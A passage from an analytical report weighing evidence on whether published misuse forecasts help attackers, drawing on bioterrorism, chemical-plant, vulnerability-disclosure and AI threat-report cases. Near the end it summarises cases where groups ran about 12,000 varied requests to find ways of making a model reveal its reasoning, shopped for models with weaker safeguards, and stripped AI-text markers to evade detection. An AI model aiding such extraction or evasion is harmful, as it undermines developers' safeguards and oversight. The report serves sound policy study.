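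Detlefsen also thought Alberts had too narrow an idea of who might be reading. Al-Qaeda might already know about botulinum toxin, but a disturbed person at home might not, and could copy an idea from a newspaper. Detlefsen's own evidence was thin, consisting of a theory about carjacking and the number of search results for "copycat" and "Columbine". But he also quoted a summary of work by the criminologist Ray Surette, who found that copycat crime is common enough to matter. Publicity seemed to affect criminals' techniques more than their wish to commit crimes, and the typical copier was a career thief, not a first-time violent offender. That fits al-Zawahiri's message fairly well, since he also had the motive before he heard about the method. However, Surette was studying reports of crimes that had already happened, and a forecast may inspire less copying than a report of a successful crime.

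Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, objected on different grounds. He thought Wein and Liu were wrong about several of their assumptions, above all how easily terrorists could obtain the toxin. Another disputed assumption was how well heat destroys the toxin, which Wein had estimated from published experiments with other foods. Detlefsen wrote that government experiments with milk gave more reassuring results but were not publicly available. Wein had therefore overstated the danger partly because the reassuring evidence was secret, which is much like the error Alberts had warned about.

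Publication, or the controversy over it, changed how defenders acted. Some dairies began to heat milk more than the law required. The Department of Homeland Security paid for work on a rapid test, although testing proved harder than the estimate of one cent per gallon suggests. David Acheson of the FDA pointed out that American tankers make about a million milk deliveries a year. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of them would produce 10,000 false alarms a year, so the department wanted a test that was wrong less than once in a million.

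The extra heating carried its own danger. *Listeria*, a bacterium that can kill, sometimes gets into milk after pasteurisation, and food-safety researchers found that it grows better in milk pasteurised at the higher temperature. They estimated that if every American dairy made the change, deaths from *Listeria* in pasteurised milk would rise from 18 a year to 670. Only some dairies had made it, so the real increase would have been smaller. Even so, the clearest danger to the public from this episode came from a well-meant defence. Exaggerating a threat can do harm by prompting such defences, even if no attacker ever reads the document.

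More than 500 newspapers covered the story, according to Detlefsen. The attempt to block the paper must have contributed, since a mathematical model of dairy logistics would not normally attract that much interest. There is no public record of anyone carrying out the attack Wein and Liu described.

### Chemical plants' worst-case scenarios

The dispute over chemical plants concerned a whole database of risk management plans. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required plants that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals to write these plans, and about 15,000 had to do so by June 1999. Each plan included estimates of how far a chemical could spread in a worst-case accident and how many people lived within that distance. The EPA meant to put the plans on the internet so that residents could see what was near them and press companies to make the plants safer.

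The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a searchable national list would let a terrorist anywhere in the world find the plants where a release would endanger the most people. The EPA agreed to keep the worst-case scenarios off its website, but anyone could still have requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them. In August 1999, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenarios from these requests for at least a year. It also ordered the government to assess both the added risk of terrorism from posting the scenarios and the safety benefits of public access.

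The Justice Department assessed the risk of attack and reported in April 2000. It judged that there was a real risk of terrorists trying to cause a chemical release, and that a national database on the internet would help them compare targets. This was a forecast, because nobody had yet put such a database online. The EPA assessed whether publication would reduce accidents, relying on experience with the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register of factories' emissions. Companies had reported large reductions in emissions after the register began, and the EPA expected publicity about accidents to have a similar effect. The agencies had no common measure for comparing the risk of attack with the reduction in accidents.

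The government decided to provide paper copies of the scenarios in at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors could take notes but not make photocopies. They could look up any plants in the area where they lived or worked, and up to ten others each month. At ten a month, reading all 15,000 scenarios would take 125 years.

The rule was clever because families and attackers needed different information. A family wants to know about the plant at the end of the road, and could still find that out with some inconvenience. An attacker choosing a target gains most from comparing thousands of plants, which the rule made very slow for one person. It also slowed journalists and researchers who wanted to find and shame the worst plants, since they couldn't do that by reading only about the plants near them.

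After the attacks of September 2001, the EPA removed the remaining parts of the plans from its website. In 2023 a volunteer group, the Data Liberation Project, published a copy of the database that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The copy did not include the worst-case scenarios. In March 2024 the EPA opened an online search tool that covered similar information. Chemical industry groups asked the next administration to take the tool down on security grounds, and the EPA did so in April 2025. The public could then get the information from the EPA only through reading rooms and information requests. Anyone who had downloaded the volunteers' copy still had it, so the withdrawal probably inconvenienced residents more than it did determined attackers.

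Environmental groups had argued all along that the danger came from the chemicals stored on site rather than from the public database. Washington's main sewage works had kept large amounts of chlorine on site for years. The September 2001 attacks, rather than the published scenarios, finally persuaded its managers to switch to a safer chemical, which they did within weeks. After that, it no longer mattered who could look up the plant's worst-case scenario.

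### RAND's survey of public maps

Many other agencies also took maps and databases offline after September 2001, often in a hurry and without a shared test for which information was dangerous. The government's mapping and imagery agency asked the research organisation RAND to develop one. John Baker, Beth Lachman and their colleagues published the result, *Mapping the Risks*, in 2004. It is still one of the few attempts to measure how much of the information made public would help an attacker.

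The researchers first considered what an attacker would need to know to choose an important site, such as a power station or an airport, and plan an attack on it. They then identified 629 datasets describing places that federal agencies offered to the public, and judged whether each would be useful to an attacker or critical, meaning that the attack could not go ahead without it. Finally, they checked whether similar information was available elsewhere, using a sample of more than 300 sources from companies, local governments, universities and other non-federal publishers.

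| Judgement | Share of the 629 datasets | Number this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Critical to an attacker | None | 0 |
| Potentially useful | Fewer than 6% | At most 37 |
| Useful and hard to find elsewhere | Fewer than 1% | At most 6 |

Agencies had already withdrawn the few datasets in the last row. Baker and colleagues attributed the low numbers partly to attackers' freedom to choose among many targets and methods, an assumption also made in formal models of strategic attackers. An attacker with that freedom seldom depends on one source. Someone who has chosen a target needs current details, such as the guards' routines, which national maps seldom include. He would often learn more by visiting the site.

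The RAND study is good evidence against taking large amounts of information offline, but weaker evidence about forecasts. RAND's analysts judged what would be useful to attackers without any attacker's input. They also counted datasets individually, which misses what someone might learn by combining several.

A larger difference is that misuse forecasts contain expert judgement, which is harder to replace than the physical facts recorded in most of the 629 datasets. Other people could also record those facts, so substitutes were common, but an attacker can't get expert judgement by visiting a site. If somebody repeated RAND's exercise with risk rankings and red-team summaries, the share of hard-to-replace documents would probably be well above 1%.

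### The Policy Analysis Market

In 2003 the Pentagon came close to publishing forecasts that changed by the minute. Its research agency, DARPA, was paying for the Policy Analysis Market, in which traders would buy and sell contracts on political, economic and military conditions in eight Middle Eastern countries. A contract might pay $1 if an event happened and nothing otherwise, so a price of 20 cents would mean that traders as a group thought the event had roughly a 20% chance. The economist Robin Hanson, of George Mason University, helped design the market.

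On 28 July two senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the Pentagon's market as a government betting shop for terrorism. The project's website had included sample contracts on an assassination and a missile attack, which made the charge easy to believe. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had traded. John Poindexter, who ran the office responsible, soon resigned.

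Most of the anger was about the morality of betting on deaths and about terrorists profiting from attacks they were planning. Critics also said terrorists would learn from the prices. Plotters might take a high price on an attack in one country as a sign that its defences were weak, or a sudden rise as a sign that somebody had found out about their plan.

Hanson replied that the critics had misunderstood the market's purpose. Its main contracts would have covered broad topics such as a country's stability, and a plotter could learn very little about where to put a bomb from a price for unrest in Jordan over three months. In a later paper, *Designing Real Terrorism Futures*, Hanson considered markets that would forecast attacks themselves, and accepted that organisers might sometimes need to hide prices from the public while still taking bets.

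The first reply is convincing for the market DARPA meant to run, but less so for the sample contracts. Hiding the prices would remove most of the remaining danger, but it would also make the forecasts somewhat less accurate, because traders correct prices by betting against those that look wrong. Because the market was cancelled, nobody learned whether the forecasts would have been any good or whether terrorists would have taken any notice of them.

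### What the absence of attacks can show

Attacks of this kind are so rare that the lack of one after these disputes is too weak to show that publication was safe, as its supporters infer, or that restrictions worked, as supporters of secrecy can argue. Leitenberg (2009) noted in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* that bioterrorism killed no US citizens in the twentieth century and had killed five in the twenty-first by 2009.

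Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious attack on the milk supply over 20 years was 1% if the paper had no effect on terrorists, and 2% if it doubled the risk. Someone who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely then sees 20 years pass without an attack. The new probability that the paper doubled the risk is

0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.99) ≈ 49.7%

Two decades without an attack have lowered the estimate from 50% to 49.7%. A single attack would have raised it to about 67%, but investigators would still have had to find out whether the attacker knew of the paper.

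A correct warning can also be hard to confirm, because it may lead people to prevent the attack. In June 2003 the US government announced a high probability that al-Qaeda would attack with a weapon of mass destruction within two years. No such attack occurred. Mowatt-Larssen asks whether officials had exaggerated the threat, misread the intelligence or stopped the plot, and any of these would be consistent with the lack of an attack. He also warns analysts not to assume there is no threat just because they have no information about one.

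The surviving records are a poor sample. Al-Zawahiri's message became public only because a reporter happened to buy the computer that held it. Other groups may have written similar things on computers that nobody recovered, so his message is unlikely to be the only case. The records also overstate how often terrorists notice warnings, because a warning that a terrorist admits to having noticed becomes a standard example, while nobody keeps a list of the ones terrorists ignored.

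Between 2000 and 2005, American officials and research institutes ran well-publicised exercises simulating terrorist attacks with smallpox and plague. There is no good public evidence that al-Qaeda ever grew either pathogen. The difficulty of the work may explain this better than a lack of interest, but it suggests that repeated warnings about a weapon are not enough to enable a group to produce it.

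The five deaths Leitenberg counted came from anthrax letters mailed in the United States in 2001. The FBI eventually blamed an American scientist who had worked on anthrax for years at an army laboratory. If the FBI was right, the only person to kill Americans with a biological weapon in this period already had the skill and material, and did not need a public warning to give him the idea.

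## Evidence from software vulnerabilities

Attacks on computers happen constantly and often leave records, so researchers can count how often attackers tried to use a particular software flaw before and after it became public. Terrorist attacks are too rare for a similar comparison to show whether a publication encouraged them.

### Why publication could raise or lower attacks

A person who finds a flaw in a program can tell everyone at once, which security researchers call *full disclosure*, or tell the program's maker and wait for a patch. Supporters argue that full disclosure makes companies write patches sooner and lets users protect themselves in the meantime. Opponents reply that it tells attackers about the flaw while users are still exposed. *The Price of Restricting Vulnerability Publications* (Granick, 2005) adds that secrecy does little good once a patch exists, because attackers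 can learn from the patch what it repairs and then attack people who have not installed it.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, set out the attacker's side as a sum. Someone who makes *k* attempts on machines chosen at random can expect a profit of

ρ*kn*(1 − θ) − *C*₀ − *ck*

Here *n* is the share of machines with the flaw, θ is the share whose owners have patched it, and ρ is what a successful attack is worth. *C*₀ is the cost of writing or buying an exploit, and *c* is the cost of each attempt.

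In an invented example, an exploit costs $600, each attempt costs 10 cents and each success is worth $10. One machine in five has the flaw, and half the owners of those machines have patched it. A thousand attempts then bring in about $1,000 and cost $700. Once 80% of those owners have patched, the same thousand attempts bring in $400, which is less than they cost, and the attacker would do better to try something else.

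Publishing a flaw should increase attacks by telling more attackers about it and making it easier to exploit, but it should also reduce attacks by leading owners to protect their machines. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, so Arora and colleagues then counted attacks.

### Fourteen honeypots

A *honeypot* is a computer connected to the internet as bait. It has no legitimate visitors, so attacks on it are easy to recognise. Arora and colleagues used traffic recorded by 14 honeypots during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for patterns that identify attempts to use each one. This let them also count attempts made before the flaws became public.

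Attackers tried to use only 44 of the 328 flaws. The average secret flaw attracted 0.55 attacks per machine per day, compared with 0.45 for published flaws without a patch and 0.07 for patched ones. These averages are weak evidence that secrecy leads to more attacks, because about three quarters of the 0.55 comes from the first period alone and attackers may have preferred some flaws to others. Arora and colleagues therefore looked at how attacks changed as flaws moved from secret to published to patched, and estimated the effects in two main ways.

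| Effect on attacks per machine per day | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw | Publishing and patching a secret flaw together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing changes between periods | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Regression with a separate baseline for each flaw | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

Both methods suggest that publication increased attacks, but their estimates of the increase differ widely. The +0.74 figure is shaky because more than two fifths of it comes from a single interval in which attacks on the secret flaws happened to fall sharply. The methods give conflicting results on whether patching an already public flaw reduces attacks. A third model, which accounted for the time since each flaw was published or patched, estimated that patching a public flaw sharply reduced attacks. However, it also predicted dozens of attacks per machine per day, when the real averages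 were below one.

Arora and colleagues found that attackers took an average of 40 days to start using a flaw published without a patch, but 16 days when a patch came out with it. They concluded that patches give attackers new information. That is plausible, since a patch shows which part of a program needed repair. However, companies may also have been quicker to patch the flaws that attackers found most attractive.

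### Alerts from 960 firms

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, by Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra, used much more data. A security company had collected alerts from 2006 and 2007 from its clients' intrusion detection systems, which monitor a network for signs of attack. In a post for LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra put the total at 2.4 billion alerts from 960 firms. They matched the alerts to a national database of flaws and compared flaws that went through full disclosure with those that went through limited disclosure.

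The study used three statistical models to estimate how the number of attacked firms grew over time, the chance that a firm not yet attacked would be attacked on a given day, and the number of attacks. Under full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and the daily risk of a first attack was higher. The total number of attacks was about the same, because they also ended sooner. Full disclosure had a greater effect when many other flaws were being disclosed, perhaps because attackers take advantage of periods when security staff are busy.

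*The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier paper on the same firms, found a slight decrease in the total number of attacks. The two results are close enough that neither supports a claim that publication greatly changes the number of attacks on a flaw over its lifetime.

Ransbotham and Mitra think attacks ended sooner because firms put defences in place sooner and attackers then moved on to other flaws, so they decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their explanation fits the data, but the firms in the study paid a specialist company to monitor their networks. A dentist's surgery with one old computer would also face the early attacks, but might not get the early defences. The researchers also could not randomly assign flaws to the two kinds of disclosure. People may be more likely to publish a flaw immediately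 when the software's maker has ignored them, and flaws that makers ignore may differ in other ways that matter to attackers.

### Attacks that began before disclosure

A *zero-day attack* uses a flaw before the public knows about it. Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitras presented a study of such attacks at a conference in 2012 and summarised it in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (2013). They used data from 11 million Windows computers in ordinary daily use, whose owners had agreed to share it with the antivirus company Symantec. The data included a record of the programs downloaded to these computers.

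The researchers started with flaws that were already public and identified malicious files known to exploit them. They then searched the download records for the first appearance of each file. If someone had downloaded a file before the flaw it exploited became public, the researchers had found a zero-day attack.

"Before We Knew It" identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before they were publicly disclosed, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with the shortest lasting 19 days and the longest 30 months. Fifteen of the 18 flaws affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers studied, but there were large exceptions, including the Conficker worm, which infected about 370,000 machines undetected over more than two months.

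Bilge and Dumitras reported that the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000 after disclosure. The chart behind this often-repeated figure counts distinct malicious files, not attacks. Between 183 and 85,000 more of these files appeared each day. Criminals can repackage the same exploit in many files, and they have more reason to do so after disclosure, when antivirus software starts to recognise the old ones. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain the whole increase and thought criminals were also adding proven exploits to other malware. The number of attacks therefore probably did rise a great deal, but the chart does not establish that it rose by a factor of 100,000.

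Some attackers knew about these 18 flaws for an average of ten months before disclosure, and most of them used the knowledge against a small number of targets. Disclosure led many others to exploit the flaws. This weakens the argument that publishing does no harm because attackers already know, and an author who is told that "criminals are already doing this" has reason to ask how many are.

Bilge and Dumitras also found that, among flaws that attackers began to use only after disclosure, 42% had exploits within 30 days. More recent figures suggest that publication often comes too late to prompt the first attacks, although it may still inform later attackers. According to Bright Defense's *80+ Zero-Day Exploit Statistics*, the security company VulnCheck found that about 29% of the flaws known to have been exploited in 2025 had evidence of exploitation on or before the day of publication,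 compared with about 24% in 2024.

### Why more attacks need not mean more harm

All three research teams counted attempts or malicious files, and none measured losses. Arora and colleagues acknowledged that damage might be low even when attacks increased, because users might already have patched their machines. For example, attackers might make 1,000 attempts to use a secret flaw and succeed in 30% of them, causing 300 break-ins. After publication they might make 5,000 attempts but succeed in only 4%, causing 200 break-ins, because most owners have patched. Break-ins would then have fallen by a third even though attempts rose fivefold. If owners patched more slowly, the same increase in attempts could produce far more break-ins than before.

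Break-ins also differ in how much harm they do. A spy who uses a secret flaw to read a company's designs for ten months may do more damage than a thousand automated attacks on machines that hold little of value. Disclosure can end that kind of spying. Bilge and Dumitras mention that buyers of new exploits sometimes pay in instalments, which continue only while the flaw remains unpatched. Disclosure therefore hurts people who already have a secret exploit and helps those who don't. It also shifts the harm from the few targets that skilled attackers mostly choose to people who are slow to install patches, such as small firms with nobody to do it.

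A study that follows one flaw also misses effects on other flaws and on later software. If attackers switch from another flaw to the newly published one, attacks on the published flaw rise without any increase in the total. Arora and colleagues cite evidence that early disclosure leads companies to release patches earlier, and that companies lose stock-market value when somebody announces a flaw in their products. Both effects could make later software safer, but a honeypot would not detect them.

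Disclosing a software flaw creates work even if no attack follows. Shostack's *Towards an Economic Analysis of Disclosure* lists some of it. The company has to assess the flaw and write a patch, security firms have to update their products, and many users have to decide whether the flaw matters to them and test the patch. Good technical detail in a disclosure can reduce several parts of this work, so leaving it out can add to it.

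The evidence that publishing a flaw leads to earlier and more widespread attacks is fairly good, because it comes from different sources of data. The evidence that publication increases the total number of attacks over the flaw's lifetime is much weaker, and these studies can't establish whether it increases the damage.

### A public forecast of attacks

The closest thing in software to a misuse forecast is a ranking of which flaws attackers will use next. FIRST, an international association of security teams, has published one since April 2021, called the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). For every publicly catalogued flaw, EPSS gives the probability that somebody will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. FIRST updates the scores daily, and anyone can download them for free.

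Companies need help deciding which software flaws to fix first because they have far too many to fix at once. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research showing that firms repair only about 15.5% of their open flaws in a month. Between July 2016 and the end of 2022, EPSS's data partners saw attempts to exploit only 6.4% of known flaws (12,243 of 192,035).

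A machine-learning model produces the scores from patterns that connect past attacks with facts about each flaw. The third version used 1,477 such facts, including the flaw's age, the maker of the software, words in the official description, mentions on Twitter and whether anyone had published code to exploit it. That version combined many simple decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. According to *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025), the fourth version came out in March 2025, when the system's data partners were seeing attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month.

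The forecasts are easy to check a month later by seeing whether the attacks happened. FIRST's *The EPSS Model* compares two ways of choosing which of 139,473 flaws to fix, based on their status on 1 October 2023. One uses the older Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Attackers tried to use 3,852 of the flaws in the 30 days after 1 October.

| Fix every flaw with | Share of all flaws to fix | Share of attacked flaws fixed | Share of fixed flaws that attackers tried |
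|---|---|---|---|
| A CVSS score of at least 7 | 57.4% | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| An EPSS score of at least 10% | 2.7% | 63.2% | 65.2% |

A company following the EPSS rule would do about a twentieth of the work and still deal with most of the flaws under attack. (FIRST uses the 10% threshold as an example and does not recommend any particular threshold.) *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) notes that EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would do, so a company has to judge that for itself.

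### What attackers could learn from the scores

Jacobs and colleagues considered whether attackers might use EPSS. If most defenders fixed high-scoring flaws first, attackers could switch to low-scoring ones, and a risk ranking might encourage the same kind of switch. Attackers could also try to manipulate the scores by planting false signals on sites such as GitHub or Twitter. Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence that either had happened. They were well placed to notice, but they said that a proper investigation was outside the scope of their paper.

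The scores seem to help attackers only a little. In October 2023, 135,738 flaws had scores below 10%, and attackers used about 1% of these in the following month, so low scores would hardly have narrowed a search for neglected flaws. High scores narrow the search much more, but they mostly describe flaws that other attackers are already using. Published exploit code influences the scores more than any other kind of information, and attackers can look for it themselves. But the scores also give them a weighting of all these signals that they can't easily get elsewhere, which FIRST works out using attack data from its commercial partners.

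FIRST does not share that data, the model or its code. FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* cites commercial reasons and the complexity of the system. The partners sell information about current attacks, and scores that responded to those attacks would reveal some of it. FIRST therefore uses attack data to train each version of the model but leaves recent attacks out of the daily scores. The arrangement resembles aggregated release, although nobody designed it to keep information from criminals. The drawback for defenders is that if attackers did move to low-scoring flaws, the daily scores would not respond directly to the new attacks and would not fully correct until FIRST retrained the model.

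### The government's list of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds a flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue when there is a clear remedy, such as a patch, and the agency has reliable evidence that attackers have used the flaw. A 2021 directive required federal agencies to fix the listed flaws by set dates. Attackers can therefore learn from the catalogue which flaws others have exploited, and that a large group of defenders is about to fix them.

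FIRST describes two ways attackers might respond when a flaw is added to the catalogue. They might use the flaw less, because defenders will hurry to fix it, or the listing might draw their attention to it and increase attacks days or months later. FIRST records the dates needed to test this, which are when each flaw is listed and when attacks occur, but it gives no figures for either response.

The available numbers don't show whether attackers abandon a flaw because CISA lists it. Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* found just under 100 flaws in CISA's catalogue that attackers had used at some time but that showed no activity in September 2023. Attackers may have given up on them because CISA listed them, or because the affected software was disappearing anyway. Separating the two explanations would require comparing these flaws with similar ones that CISA did not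 list.

Nucleus Security's *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* examined 22 of the 122 flaws that CISA added to its KEV catalogue between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that their EPSS scores moved 121 times more after listing than before. This does not by itself show that attackers reacted to the listings, because EPSS scores are forecasts, not counts of attacks. The third version of the EPSS model also used presence in the KEV catalogue as an input, so if the current version still does, a listing can raise a score without any change in attackers' behaviour.

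Attackers have other lists to choose from. Metasploit is a widely used toolkit for testing security, and it contains ready-made exploits. In December 2022 attackers tried about 53% of the flaws in the KEV catalogue and about 61% of those with a Metasploit exploit, Jacobs and colleagues found. The Metasploit flaws also covered 14.9% of everything under attack, compared with 5.9% for the government's list. A beginner would get far more from the toolkit, which supplies the method as well as the choice of target. (The sensors that supply these figures mostly see automated attacks over networks, so they may miss some of the targeted attacks that the catalogue includes.)

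### Leaks before a patch

Granick thought leaks were inevitable once the finder of a flaw shared it, even with a trusted group. A rumour can then reach attackers before there is a patch. None of the attack-count studies measured this case separately.

If word gets out that a program used by many websites has a serious flaw, and the program's source code is public, an attacker could set AI models to look for the flaw. Even a vague rumour would give him reason to pay for the search, and a hint about where to look would make it cheaper, as it did for Sean Heelan and Google.

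A leak about an unpatched flaw could do harm even if no attack succeeded, because website owners might restrict access to their own sites until they had a patch. If attacks began after the patch came out, investigators might not be able to tell whether the attackers had learned of the flaw from the leak, from the patch or on their own.

### What most AI misuse lacks

Ransbotham and Mitra observed that attacks ended earlier, but this depended on defenders being able to respond effectively, such as by installing a patch. Voice cloning and many other misuse routes have no equally quick remedy. Publishing a forecast of one of these routes may still cause attacks to start earlier, but there is less reason to expect them to end earlier.

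Software researchers could also count attacks because each flaw has a public reference number and attempts to use it often leave a recognisable pattern in network traffic. Voice-cloning fraud has no equivalent reference number or traffic pattern. People who hang up on a suspicious call seldom report it, and those who lose money may never learn that the voice was artificial. As a result, nobody could chart voice-cloning attempts before and after UCL published its ranking in August 2020. AI companies that host their own models are better placed because they can record what users request, but they have no such record for models that people download and run on their own computers.

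## Evidence from AI misuse so far

Evidence about AI misuse comes mainly from AI companies' threat reports, studies of criminal forums, and tests of how well AI can turn a description of a flaw into an attack. None of these sources was designed to test whether published misuse forecasts help attackers, so their evidence on that question is indirect. But two older warnings can be compared with what happened afterwards.

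### The 2018 forecast

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen co-authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The report looked about five years ahead and described threats to computers, people's physical safety and politics, illustrating some of them with short stories. In one, the administrator of a building's security robots sees an advert for a model train set and downloads a brochure that contains malware. In another, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister.

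Attackers now use many of the forecast routes. The examples below come from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), in which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes misuse it found and tried to stop.

| Route named in 2018 | Example reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Automated, tailored phishing | Suspected Russian spies automated most of a phishing operation, from registering web addresses to sending the emails |
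| Automated search for software flaws | A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates collected more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month |
| Software that converses with victims | A dating-app company ran over 4,700 AI personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks |
| Copying a model by questioning it | Seven Chinese AI companies used Claude's answers to train their own models |
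| State surveillance of dissidents | A consultant built a system for Mali's intelligence service to monitor about 25 million SIM cards |
| Swarms of armed drones | A Russian freelance team tested control software on real circuit boards |

The forecast's scenario of a cleaning robot killing a finance minister has not yet happened. Its three areas did not include biological weapons. Most of the cases in the table happened about three years after the period it covered, although governments were using AI for surveillance well before then.

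A forecast by competent people should often come true whether or not any criminal reads it, so the table doesn't show that criminals took their ideas from the forecasts. Brundage and colleagues considered what the technology could nearly do and who would want to use it, and criminals could do the same. Some of the ideas were already public. For example, Brundage and colleagues cited two researchers who had shown in 2016 that a program could write phishing messages tailored to individual Twitter users. Capable models also became cheap and widely available between 2018 and 2026, which would probably have led to most of these crimes anyway.

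Showing that the forecast had an effect would require finding a trace of it in what attackers did. If attackers repeated a peculiar mistake from a forecast, that could show they had copied it, just as some mapmakers used to draw a nonexistent street so they could prove a rival had copied their map. A correct prediction is much weaker evidence, because attackers can easily arrive at a good idea on their own.

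Timing could also suggest that a forecast helped attackers, if misuse rose soon after publication on the routes it named but not on similar routes it left out. That comparison would be hard to make for the 2018 report because it named so many routes. Its breadth also makes it less useful to an attacker, who would still have to work out which routes to try first.

### The toxic-molecule paper

The second warning was much narrower. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that used AI to look for new medicines. A Swiss government laboratory that studies chemical and biological threats invited the company to speak at a conference about how such technology might be misused. "The thought had never previously struck us," they later wrote with Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*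 (2022).

To prepare for the conference, the company had its model search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours, it generated about 40,000 that scored above the chosen threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the model predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers did not make or test any of them, or work out how to make them.

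They published to alert colleagues who, like them, had never considered the danger, but they withheld the molecules. They recommended ethics training for scientists and controls on who could use such models. They acknowledged that they had "crossed a grey moral boundary", and that they could delete the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

Critics questioned how much danger the experiment had revealed. The chemist Derek Lowe pointed out on his blog that a person who wanted to cause havoc would not need a new compound, because the known nerve agents are terrible enough. The toxicity was also only predicted, and an attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients, make the substance without dying and find a way to spread it. The paper gives almost no help to a terrorist group that lacks chemists.

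The argument is weaker for a government laboratory, which might have the chemists it needs and want a substance that inspectors would not recognise. The idea itself would be useful to such a laboratory, and the paper disclosed it even though it withheld the molecules. The authors were surprised by it, which suggests that it was not obvious even to specialists who already had the software. However, the Swiss laboratory had thought of the general problem before it invited them, and laboratories that work on chemical weapons presumably had too. The paper is therefore a plausible attention hazard for a small number of capable readers, but there is no public evidence that any of them acted on it.

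In one of Anthropic's cases, which comes close to this situation, a researcher in a state-supported programme used Claude to build a collection of venom molecules and a system for improving them. The stated aim was to find painkillers and other medicines, but some of the molecules cause paralysis. The researcher cited journal articles that discussed how protein design could be misused, which Anthropic took as a sign that the researcher knew the work could be dangerous. Careful scientists cite such articles too, and Anthropic did not assert that anyone in its biology cases intended harm. The citations show that people doing sensitive work read published warnings, but not that the warnings gave this researcher the idea.

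### What attackers read, according to Anthropic

Anthropic's report covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons and the unauthorised copying of models. Those involved included suspected state hackers, criminals out for money, spyware companies, propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are not a sample of ordinary misuse.

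The company said it had a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. It hoped that other developers would recognise similar patterns on their own systems, and that governments and civil society would better understand new threats. In the biology cases, it withheld the names of countries and institutions and some details of the organisms and techniques. It said this was because the people were working scientists who might be harmed if identified.

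None of the written case studies describes anyone using a misuse forecast or one of Anthropic's earlier threat reports. Several describe people using other published material:

- An affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions, which are reports of flaws that researchers send to companies for a reward, while preparing attacks on particular targets.
- An Iranian user compiled lists of known flaws in ships' satellite terminals and other naval equipment.
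- At least two hacking operations used public software such as PentAGI, which automates many of the steps in an attack.
- A Chinese intelligence writer asked about a microwave weapon only days after its public disclosure.

Most of this material is far more specific than a typical forecast. It supplies weaknesses and methods, and these attackers already knew what kind of attack they wanted to carry out. That is some evidence that a general ranking would have helped them little. It is weaker evidence about beginners, because a beginner who reads a ranking, makes a clumsy attempt and gives up would not appear in a collection of notable cases.

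The Chinese-speaking group in the table above had also set thirteen AI agents to collect official publications, military doctrine and policy sources on a schedule. Another program summarised and scored the results. Anthropic did not mention misuse forecasts among the documents collected. But because attackers can have software read for them, an author can no longer assume they will ignore a policy document that is long and dull.

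In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out most of a hacking campaign. By September 2026, Anthropic reported, the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. The 2025 report may have contributed by publicizing the method. Anthropic instead pointed to public attack software that gives anyone who downloads it much of the same tooling. Improving models would also have made the method more attractive. The order of events fits all three explanations, and the later report doesn't include evidence that would distinguish between them.

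Many of the attackers learned by trial and error. One Chinese AI company sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique, to find out which would make it reveal its reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, gave up on copying the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

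That is substitution, but no public ranking of safeguards seems to have prompted it. The case supports the conclusion from Swire's model that secrecy does not protect a filter for long if people can test it repeatedly. A published comparison of safeguards could still have saved Zhipu some failed attempts, and it would be more useful to someone without the accounts or staff to run thousands of tests.

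### What OpenAI and Google have seen

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports clearer signs of attackers following public discussion. After people had been saying online for months that long dashes were a sign of AI-written text, one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove the dashes, or seems to have removed them by hand. OpenAI concluded that the scammers knew about the discussion.

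A scammer has little reason to worry about dashes unless other people have started to treat them as suspicious, so the worry is a sign of outside influence of the kind that is missing for the 2018 forecast. However, it shows influence on how scammers avoid detection, not on which crimes they choose. Publishing a simple test for spotting AI-generated messages also carries a risk, because the people who write the messages can apply the test first.

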